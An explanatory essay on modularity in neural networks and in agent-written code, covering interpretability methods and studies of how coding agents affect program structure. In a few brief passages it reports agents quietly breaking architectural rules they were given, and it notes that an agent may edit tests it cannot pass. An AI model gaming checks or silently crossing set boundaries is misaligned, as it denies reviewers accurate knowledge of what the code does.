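Their networks mostly had the first property. In one network that could both add and multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at the input and output. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

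For the second property, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to take four numbers and return two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. A programmer would write one function for addition and call it twice, but one type of network learned addition separately for each sum. When they deleted the weights it needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100 percent to 2 percent, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 100.

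One suggestion is that reuse is hard for a network because the same weights have to both carry data to a module and transform it. In ordinary code, a function call passes the data with almost no extra work from the programmer. If a network learns two separate copies of addition, changing one leaves the other alone, but anyone correcting a mistake has to find both.

A mask shows only that some subset of the weights can do the job. The full network may do it differently, and later researchers found large differences.

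### More features than neurons

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI write that neurons in language models activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. One hypothesis for why is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

Suppose two neurons have to record whether an email mentions a card, a loan or a password:

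| The email mentions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A card | 1 | 0 |
| A loan | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A password | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a loan, the next layer multiplies neuron 1 by −0.5 and neuron 2 by 0.87 and adds the results. This gives 1 for an email about a loan and −0.5 for either of the others. If the network treats negative totals as zero, the answer is right for all three kinds of email. An email that mentions both a card and a loan gives only 0.5 for each, so the scheme works well when features seldom occur together. This is often the case, because any given email leaves out most of the things it could mention.

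Because of superposition, no grouping of these two neurons separates the three features, though each feature is easy to read. Deleting neuron 1, for example, removes the card feature entirely and weakens the loan and password features. Filan's graph has a point for every neuron, so it would look tangled even if the features were neatly organised.

One response is to describe a layer's activity in terms of features. Researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent the activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They have applied this and related methods to large models, then traced how features influence one another to identify *circuits*, the sets of parts that carry out one behaviour.

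*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a measure of how much such a description captures. Researchers replace part of a model with its description, then find the point in training when the original model performed equally well. For one layer of GPT-4, described with a list of 16 million entries, that point came after 10 percent of the training computation. The measure is harsher than it sounds, because a model makes most of its progress early in training, so a small drop in performance can correspond to a large drop in computation.

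The circuits also have gaps. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), the best-known work on production models doesn't fully explain *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model bring information forward from earlier words. That work's circuits are clean for only one prompt at a time. Another group's circuits had thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of links, too many for a person to study easily.

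### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained new models on Python code in a way that prevented tangled connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections.

The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could meet a set standard with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing the circuit instead badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

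In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections, so 32 lead to other parts of the model, which is few enough to list.

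*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated method to look for readable descriptions of single weights. Among the nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, the method found a description for up to 20 to 30 percent in sparse models and 0 to 3 percent in ordinary ones. Most of these weights therefore still have no description, even in the sparse models, which were built to be easier to understand.

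Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They took an ordinary model that was already trained, then trained a new sparse model along with *bridges*, which translate activity between the two models at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change through the bridges, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

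### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at the company Goodfire or the MATS research programme, take an existing model and divide its weights into simpler pieces. The weights between two layers form a matrix. Each piece looks for one pattern in the incoming numbers and, as far as it finds that pattern, adds one fixed pattern to the output. The pieces add up to the original matrix:

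*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to a pattern *v* and adds a pattern *u*. There can be more pieces than neurons, so the method can separate features in superposition.

A matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method needs further conditions. As few pieces as possible should matter for each token, and a helper network learns to predict which ones do. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, should also leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

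Without the adversary, the method could produce one piece for each training text that reproduces the right output for that text and is marked as unnecessary everywhere else. The result would match the model on every training text without revealing anything about how the model works.

The researchers applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the method used 9,972, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token. In a separate test, they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original amount, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Feature lists for the same model grew to nearly whatever length the researchers allowed. This is good evidence that the pieces reflect something in the model, since the number in use barely changed with the number allowed.

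The pieces also cross boundaries that engineers built into the model. Designers divide attention into several *heads*, which researchers have usually studied separately, but most of the attention pieces were spread over several heads. For example, the model's attention to the previous word came largely from one pair of pieces that worked across several heads.

With all the pieces in place, the model performs as well as the original did after 82 percent of its training. With only the pieces that matter for each token, it matches the original after 8 to 12 percent of training. When the other pieces are partially removed at random instead of completely, it matches the original after 27 percent.

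| Method | Model | What it accounts for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | GPT-4, one layer | Performance at 10% of training | A list of 16 million entries |
| Weight-sparse training | New models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 20 two-way choices about Python code | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Splitting the weights | 67 million parameters, all four layers | Performance at 8 to 27% of training | A helper network about eight times the size of the model |

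Based on the dimensions in the paper, the helper network has roughly 540 million parameters. The percentages come from very different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

In one example from the paper, the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Six pieces are enough to raise this to 0.895. They form two paths, one that brings the princess's gender forward and one that recognises the verb. But the adversary could cut the probability to less than 0.0005 by partly restoring pieces left out of this circuit as irrelevant. A circuit of 150 pieces resisted the adversary much better, with a probability of 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work that finds circuits by masking, which would include Csordás's. Gao's circuits passed a stricter test than a mask alone, but Gao and colleagues also say that freezing parts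 at their average is an imperfect check.

### Reading a part and removing it

A researcher can often read information from a network without being able to remove it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, tested three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A simple classifier given only a model's internal activity was more than 85 percent accurate at identifying which of four academic subjects a question came from. But none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60 percent of its activity in a single subject.

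For each subject, they then silenced the 2 percent of neurons that most favoured it and compared the damage with that from silencing the same number of random neurons. Damage to the chosen subject was at most 2.4 times the damage to the others. The paper calls this flat, which slightly overstates it, but silencing neurons this way could not remove a model's knowledge of biology and keep its knowledge of physics.

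Languages gave the opposite result. About 1 percent of neurons had more than 60 percent of their activity on a single language (English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code). Silencing the Chinese neurons in the largest model raised its average error by 8.58 units on Chinese text and by 0.013 on English text. Averaged across the three models, silencing one language's neurons had almost no effect on the other languages.

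Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English texts have few tokens in common, so training on them changes different weights. Biology and physics questions are both in English and share much of their vocabulary. They conclude that separable parts form only where the data was already separate, but eight categories are limited evidence for such a general claim.

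Even the neurons a model uses for a particular language can support other abilities. Silencing the neurons for code lowered accuracy on maths word problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. These figures are imprecise, because the test had only 150 problems and random silencing alone moved scores by 5 to 8 points in either direction, but the direction of the effect was the same in all three models. Removing code from a model to make it smaller would therefore probably damage its arithmetic, much as deleting an old login counter can disrupt a fraud model that relies on it.

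Removing a part is also easier than replacing it. A replacement has to take the inputs the rest of the network provides and produce outputs the rest can use, and no one has written that interface down. Armstrong and colleagues only silenced neurons, so their results don't show whether anyone could replace the Chinese neurons with a better set.

### Is there a clean structure to find?

Some researchers think that networks have a real structure, but that neurons and attention heads are the wrong units for describing it. Bushnaq's finding that the number of pieces is stable supports this, as does the finding that some pieces make sense across several heads. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and ordinary models learn many of the same circuits. If so, people could study a small, legible model to learn what to look for in a large one.

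The other position is that training gives a network no reason to form clean parts. Training rewards correct predictions, so a tangled network scores as highly as a tidy one that predicts equally well. Hora needed subassemblies because an interruption destroyed unfinished work. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time and loses nothing when a part is incomplete, so Simon's argument gives little reason to expect a hierarchy in a trained network. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

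The evidence so far suggests that trained networks are partly modular. Separate languages and separable tasks seem to produce separate parts, and so does pressure to have few connections. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, made the early image networks more clustered, as the watchmaker parable might suggest, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Researchers can also encourage clustering directly. When Filan and colleagues penalised poorly clustered weights during training, a small network became more clustered with little loss of accuracy.

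The two sides mostly disagree about how the length of an accurate description of a model grows with the model's size. A count of 150 pieces for the word "her" in a model of 67 million parameters is not encouraging, but it covers only one word in one model. A better test would be to split up models ten and a hundred times larger and see whether the number of pieces per token grows much more slowly than the model does.

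### What the parts allow people to do

These methods have come closest to providing the third of Parnas's three benefits, being able to study one part at a time. Gao and colleagues worked out how a sparse model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a high average means the list is nested. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody had taken apart. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to work out, for tasks far simpler than sorting an email.

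Researchers have barely achieved the second benefit, changing one part drastically without changing the others. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that matters when the model is about to finish an emoticon such as ":)" and rewrote its output by hand so that the model would write "o" instead. The edit worked but had some side effects elsewhere. They compared it with *LoRA*, a standard way to retrain a model by adding a small set of new weights. Trained on 947 examples, LoRA made the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, it did less damage than the hand edit to nearby words but more to the rest of the text. They chose this case because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so most edits would probably work less well. A hand edit might still be useful when there are no examples to train on.

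None of these results lets separate groups work on different parts of one network. Each group would need a contract guaranteeing that the other's changes won't affect its own part. The nearest thing to one is the condition the adversary tests, that the pieces a token doesn't need can change without altering the output. In Bushnaq's model this holds only roughly. When the adversary took 20 steps searching for a harmful combination, the output moved by 0.83 on the researchers' measure of difference. After 160 steps it moved by 25, and a group relying on the condition would have had no warning of which changes were harmful.

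## Keeping the structure when AI writes the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22 to 29 percent of active projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, showed traces of coding agents by early 2026. These agents read a project's files, edit them and run the result, often with little human help.

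Programmers in a hurry blur the boundaries between modules, and an AI agent can write far more code than they can. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how agent-written code affects a program's structure.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with their own earlier design decisions. It has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new requirement and the code it has written so far, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

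In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches code. At first the tool only has to handle Python files, but the second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. By Parnas's rule, the details of each language belong in a module that hides them. An agent that scatters details of Python through the program has to rewrite much of it when the other languages are added.

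The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity had piled up in a few functions. A function's *cyclomatic complexity* is one plus the number of decisions in it, such as "if" statements. They multiplied this by the square root of the function's length in lines to get its "mass". *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. A small search tool might look like this:

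| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the search rules | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Print the results | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Find matches | 12 | 25 | 60 |

Only the last function is above 10, so erosion is 60 out of 92, or 65 percent. If an agent adds a language by putting four more decisions and 11 more lines into "Find matches", that function's mass rises to 96 and erosion rises to 75 percent. If the agent instead puts the four decisions into a separate 16-line function, erosion falls to 54 percent.

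Claude Opus 4.7 took the easier route on a problem called forge. Over eight checkpoints, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading a user's options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the latest versions of 473 open-source Python projects. The average for these human projects varied little with popularity, from 0.32 for obscure projects to 0.37 for famous ones. Erosion had risen over time in 53 percent of the 196 human projects whose histories were examined.

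The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The basic prompt asked them only to meet the specification, and nobody reviewed their work. They were also writing small programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were large and mature. In small programs, one function often handles every option a user can type.

Orlanski and colleagues also gave three OpenAI models a prompt listing habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and functions that do everything. With this prompt, erosion was 34, 45 and 58 percent lower, more than the improvement of up to a third reported in their abstract. Redundant code fell by about a third. For two of the three models, however, the code still got worse from the first checkpoint to the last. The share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test also fell, by 2.4 percentage points on average.

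It is less clear that erosion hurt the agents. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8 percent of checkpoints. But erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.02). Program length was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.21 with passing the next checkpoint and 0.50 with its cost. A tangled function may cause more trouble after fifty changes, but the benchmark stops at eight.

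GPT-5.5 was the newest model in the study, and AI companies have released stronger ones since. Newer models did not always do better, though. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

### Boundaries in established projects

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examines 151 existing Java projects. In 74 of them, the files or change history showed that developers had started using agents. The other 77 were similar projects chosen for comparison. The researchers followed each project from six months before agent adoption to six months after.

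They counted *architectural smells*, patterns in the dependencies between parts of a program that often lead to trouble. One is a cycle, in which packages (Java's groups of related code) depend on each other in a ring. Another is a package that has grown far too large. In the projects that adopted agents, smells per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7 percent relative to the others.

This looks like an improvement, but the researchers then estimated the two halves of the ratio separately. The number of smells had risen by 1.1 percent, well within what chance could produce, while the amount of code had grown by 12.8 percent. Suppose a project has 150 smells in 50,000 lines, or 3 per thousand. After these changes, it has about 152 smells in 56,400 lines, or 2.7 per thousand. The density has fallen by about a tenth although nobody has removed a smell. (The researchers' figure is lower because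 their formula adds one to each density before comparing them. Without that step, they estimate a fall of 13 percent.)

Larsen and Moghaddam found no evidence of architectural decay, but their results don't rule it out. Their margin of error for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. They also lost 29 of their original 180 projects, mostly because the analysis tool couldn't process them, and these failures were concentrated among the largest projects, where structure matters most.

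The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things in different conditions:

| | Orlanski and colleagues | Larsen and Moghaddam |
|---|---|---|
| Code | New, small programs | Established projects |
| Supervision | None | The projects' own developers |
| Measure | Complexity inside functions | Dependencies between classes and packages |
| Result | Erosion rose in 77% of runs | No clear change in the number of smells |

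Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, without having tested it, that agents may write more complex code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. This fits an earlier study they describe, by He and colleagues, in which code complexity rose by 41 percent in 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a programming tool with an agent. Warnings from automatic checkers rose by 30 percent, but the amount of code grew by roughly as much, so warnings per line hardly changed.

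An agent working in an established project can also copy its existing boundaries, while an agent starting from nothing has to invent them. A study of new projects that people and agents build together over several years would be more informative than either of these. It should measure both the complexity inside modules and the links between them, perhaps using propagation cost for the links.

### What a model notices about a design

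An agent would be more useful for maintaining a program's structure if it could detect when that structure was getting worse. Programmers judge structure partly by *coupling*, how much modules depend on one another, and *cohesion*, how well the contents of one module belong together. In *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code*, Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged Java code and tested whether models detected the damage.

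To create coupling, they changed classes (Java's basic units of code) that received their parts from outside so that the classes built specific parts themselves. To reduce cohesion, they took a class whose contents belonged together and added functions from unrelated classes.

The researchers tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, an older model. They scored coupling with F1, which counts both missed problems and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect answer. The largest version scored about 0.9 when it only had to confirm or reject a claim that two classes were tightly coupled, about 0.6 when it had to find the coupled classes itself, and 0.27 when the researchers mixed in unrelated classes. Irrelevant code hurt judgments of cohesion less, as long as the prompt gave some guidance.

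Coupling quickly gets harder to find as a program grows, because ten classes make 45 pairs to check and twenty make 190. The models wrote shorter reasoning for the open-ended coupling task than for the guided one, so they probably didn't check every pair. Newer models may do much better, but a team doesn't have to rely on a model to find the links. An ordinary program can list every link between modules, and a model or a person can then judge each one separately.

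### Writing the structure down for agents

A new employee learns a program's structure by reading code and asking colleagues. A coding agent normally starts each session with no information about the project, so developers write down the information it needs.

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) tested whether such a description helps. The agents had to build a small task-management program with separate services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. The services were not allowed to call one another and had to communicate by publishing events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.08 out of 10 when given only the list of features, and 8.42 when also given a description of the architecture.

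This exaggerates the benefit. Each figure is an average of only three attempts, and the same model wrote the code and judged it. Two of the four scores also measured whether the program followed the architecture, including rules that the agent without the description had never seen. That agent got 3 out of 10 on both, though its program provided all 25 required operations. The experiment shows that a description gets an agent to build the structure the description's author wants. It doesn't show that this structure is better for such a small program than the simpler one the agent chose by itself.

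Every format of the description also had the same gap. The program should notify the person responsible for a task when someone comments on it, but the comment service doesn't have that person's name, and the rules forbid it from calling the task service. Some agents had the part that receives requests look up the name and pass it along. Others improvised or quietly broke the rule. Anyone who draws boundaries for agents has to find dependencies like this one, as Ford did when it handed whole modules to suppliers.

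Canedo tried five ways of writing the same description, from plain prose to diagrams and lists of typed functions. The format made almost no difference for Sonnet 4.6. Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the operations from prose but all of them from the typed functions, so weaker models may need more exact descriptions.

Studies of real description files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, give mixed results. According to Ghimire and Damian's review, one found that the files reduced agents' running time and the amount of text they produced. Others found that the files increased cost with little or no gain in the number of tasks completed. Agents seem to follow explicit instructions well but get little from a general overview of the project, and the most helpful instructions tend to be prohibitions.

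A description of the code can help only if it is accurate. Ghimire and Damian compared the description files in 3,346 projects with the code. About 98 percent of the 41,090 mentions of a folder or file were correct, similar to the share in README files written for people. When a mentioned file moved or disappeared, developers usually corrected the description in the same change or not at all.

Rules about which part may use which were much less reliable. The researchers found 184 that a program could check, and at least 33 of them (18 percent) were already broken when they were written. One project forbade its business code to import a library that the code already imported in 107 places. In most cases the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first description file, and some rules described a change that the team had started but not finished.

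A colleague might know that the team is gradually removing the library, but an agent gets an instruction and 107 examples that contradict it. The simplest remedy is to write down which rules are goals and list the existing exceptions. A team can also have a program check each change against the rules, as the researchers did, though only about half of the dependency rules they found were precise enough to check this way.

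Only 14 of 7,480 later changes broke a rule, which gives some support to the idea that agents mostly respect stated boundaries. Agents had helped with 5 of the 14. The violation rate was 0.29 percent for agent-assisted changes and 0.16 percent for the others, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

### Limiting what each agent sees

A team can arrange the work so that agents can't cross module boundaries, instead of asking them to respect those boundaries. *What You See Is What It Does* (Meng and Jackson, 2025) proposes building a program from *concepts* and *synchronizations*. A concept is an independent service with one purpose that a user would recognise, such as comments, passwords or upvotes. No concept may call another or refer to its data. For example, the comment concept is the same whether people are commenting on articles or on products in a shop.

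Synchronizations are short rules that connect the concepts. A site with posts and comments might have these:

| When | Where | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator rejects a post | | Delete the post |
| The site deletes a post | A comment belongs to that post | Delete the comment |
| The site deletes a comment | | Notify its author |

If a moderator rejects a post with three comments, the rules delete the post and its comments and send three notifications. A programmer who also wants to notify the post's author adds one rule without changing the concepts. The system records which rule caused each action, so someone who wonders why a comment vanished can trace the deletion back to the moderator.

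Meng and Jackson tried this on the server side of a blogging site that programmers have built in more than a hundred versions to compare their tools. They first wrote a version by hand. Then a language model, given only one concept at a time, wrote the specification and code for each. Nearly all of these worked at the first attempt. The rules took several rounds because tests kept revealing missing ones. The standard tests didn't check that only a comment's author could delete it, so the researchers discovered that missing rule only through their own tests.

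So the difficulty moves from the concepts to the rules that connect them. Each concept can be correct while the site still lets strangers delete comments. The rules can read every concept's stored data, because otherwise programmers would have to anticipate every query a rule might need. This makes the interface wider than Parnas would have liked, since a change in how a concept presents its data may affect any rule that reads it.

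Keeping each piece of work separate may still be the most useful part of the design. Conway's law suggests that a single agent that can open every file would tend to produce more tangled code, as MacCormack and colleagues found that close-knit teams did. A model that is given only one concept has no other code to depend on. Meng and Jackson haven't yet compared their version systematically with the others, so it is too early to say whether it is easier to extend.

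A related proposal is to fix the program's structure first and have agents fill it in. People, perhaps with help from a strong model, choose the modules, the functions each one offers and the links allowed between modules. Language models can also help draft the contracts. Canedo's typed functions are a small example. Canedo also describes CodeSpec, which turns the intended architecture into automatic checks that run while the agent works. Agents with these checks passed 71.8 percent of a set of complex tasks, compared with 43.8 percent for agents with only a written description.

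More structure isn't always better. Canedo also cites work by Dente and colleagues in which extra architectural constraints lowered agents' results by an average of 30 percentage points. A structure chosen on the first day can turn out to be wrong. Someone who designed the search tool from its first requirement alone might have built it entirely around matching text, and the third checkpoint, which required matching the grammar of the code, would have exposed the mistake. A team therefore has to be willing to deliberately revisit the boundaries when the requirements change, instead of letting an agent work around them.

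### Do machines need modules?

Some people think this effort is unnecessary because modules exist to compensate for the limits of human minds. An agent can rewrite any file in seconds, so the extra revisions that Parnas's flowchart division required might hardly slow it down. If code is duplicated in ten places, it can update all ten copies. Separate modules also add overhead, such as extra calls between them, and Ulrich showed that a less modular product can perform better. The finding that erosion barely predicted the agents' later failures gives this view some support.

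The opposing argument is that models also have limits. They can take in only so much text at once, and in Orlanski and colleagues' study, longer programs cost the agents more and were associated with more failures. At roughly ten tokens a line, Chromium's 36.5 million lines would be about 365 million tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens could see less than 0.3 percent of the project at once, so something has to determine which part it sees. Meng and Jackson think modules matter more for models than for people, because the "extraordinary human capacity to tolerate complexity" has let programmers get away with neglecting modules.

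People also have to review what agents write. Suppose an agent changes how a bank stores its customers' records. If one module hides the storage, a reviewer can read that module and check it against its contract. If forty files read the records directly, the reviewer has to read all forty or trust the agent. When a payment later goes wrong, the bank has to explain to the customer what happened, and blaming its software supplier's model isn't enough. Meyer's rule for finding the faulty part works only if the system is divided into parts with contracts.

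The limit on how much text models can handle will probably matter less over time, since it may rise faster than programs grow. A higher limit won't remove the need for review and accountability. A bank could have other agents review the code, but they may miss the same errors as the first agent, and someone still has to answer for the result.

The first view is therefore reasonable for a small program that its owner will use for a week and throw away, but the second seems stronger for large systems that people rely on. However, the boundaries that suit agents may differ somewhat from those that suit people. Human teams can manage with many unwritten understandings about which module to leave alone. An agent that starts each session afresh can't pick these up over time, so the important boundaries need to be written down, and preferably enforced by a tool.

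### Half a million lines in eleven days

In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The port covered 535,496 lines, which would take about 149 hours to read at a line a second, or 13.5 hours a day for 11 days. One person could hardly have checked the work mainly by reading it, so its quality must depend largely on how the work was divided and on automatic checks.

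Both are much easier for a port than for a new program. The old program already has files and functions with settled interfaces, so agents can translate neighbouring files at the same time and consult the original to see what the other parts are supposed to do. The original also serves as a specification. Engineers can run both programs on the same input and compare the results, much as Yang and colleagues found bugs in compilers by comparing their output. Tests that examine only outward behaviour can run on the new version unchanged.

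These checks miss some behaviour that, by Hyrum's law, some users will depend on. The tests are also much weaker evidence if the agents could edit them, because an agent that can't make a test pass may change the test instead. Anyone judging a port like this should ask who controlled the tests and how much of the old program's behaviour the tests covered.

A successful port is also weak evidence about an agent's ability to design. If the agents keep the old boundaries, they are relying on decisions that people made over years, and an engineer who knew the old program can still find things in the new one. If they merge functions or add shortcuts, the new program might pass every test but be harder to change. Comparing Orlanski's measure and the number of links between files before and after the port would show which had happened.
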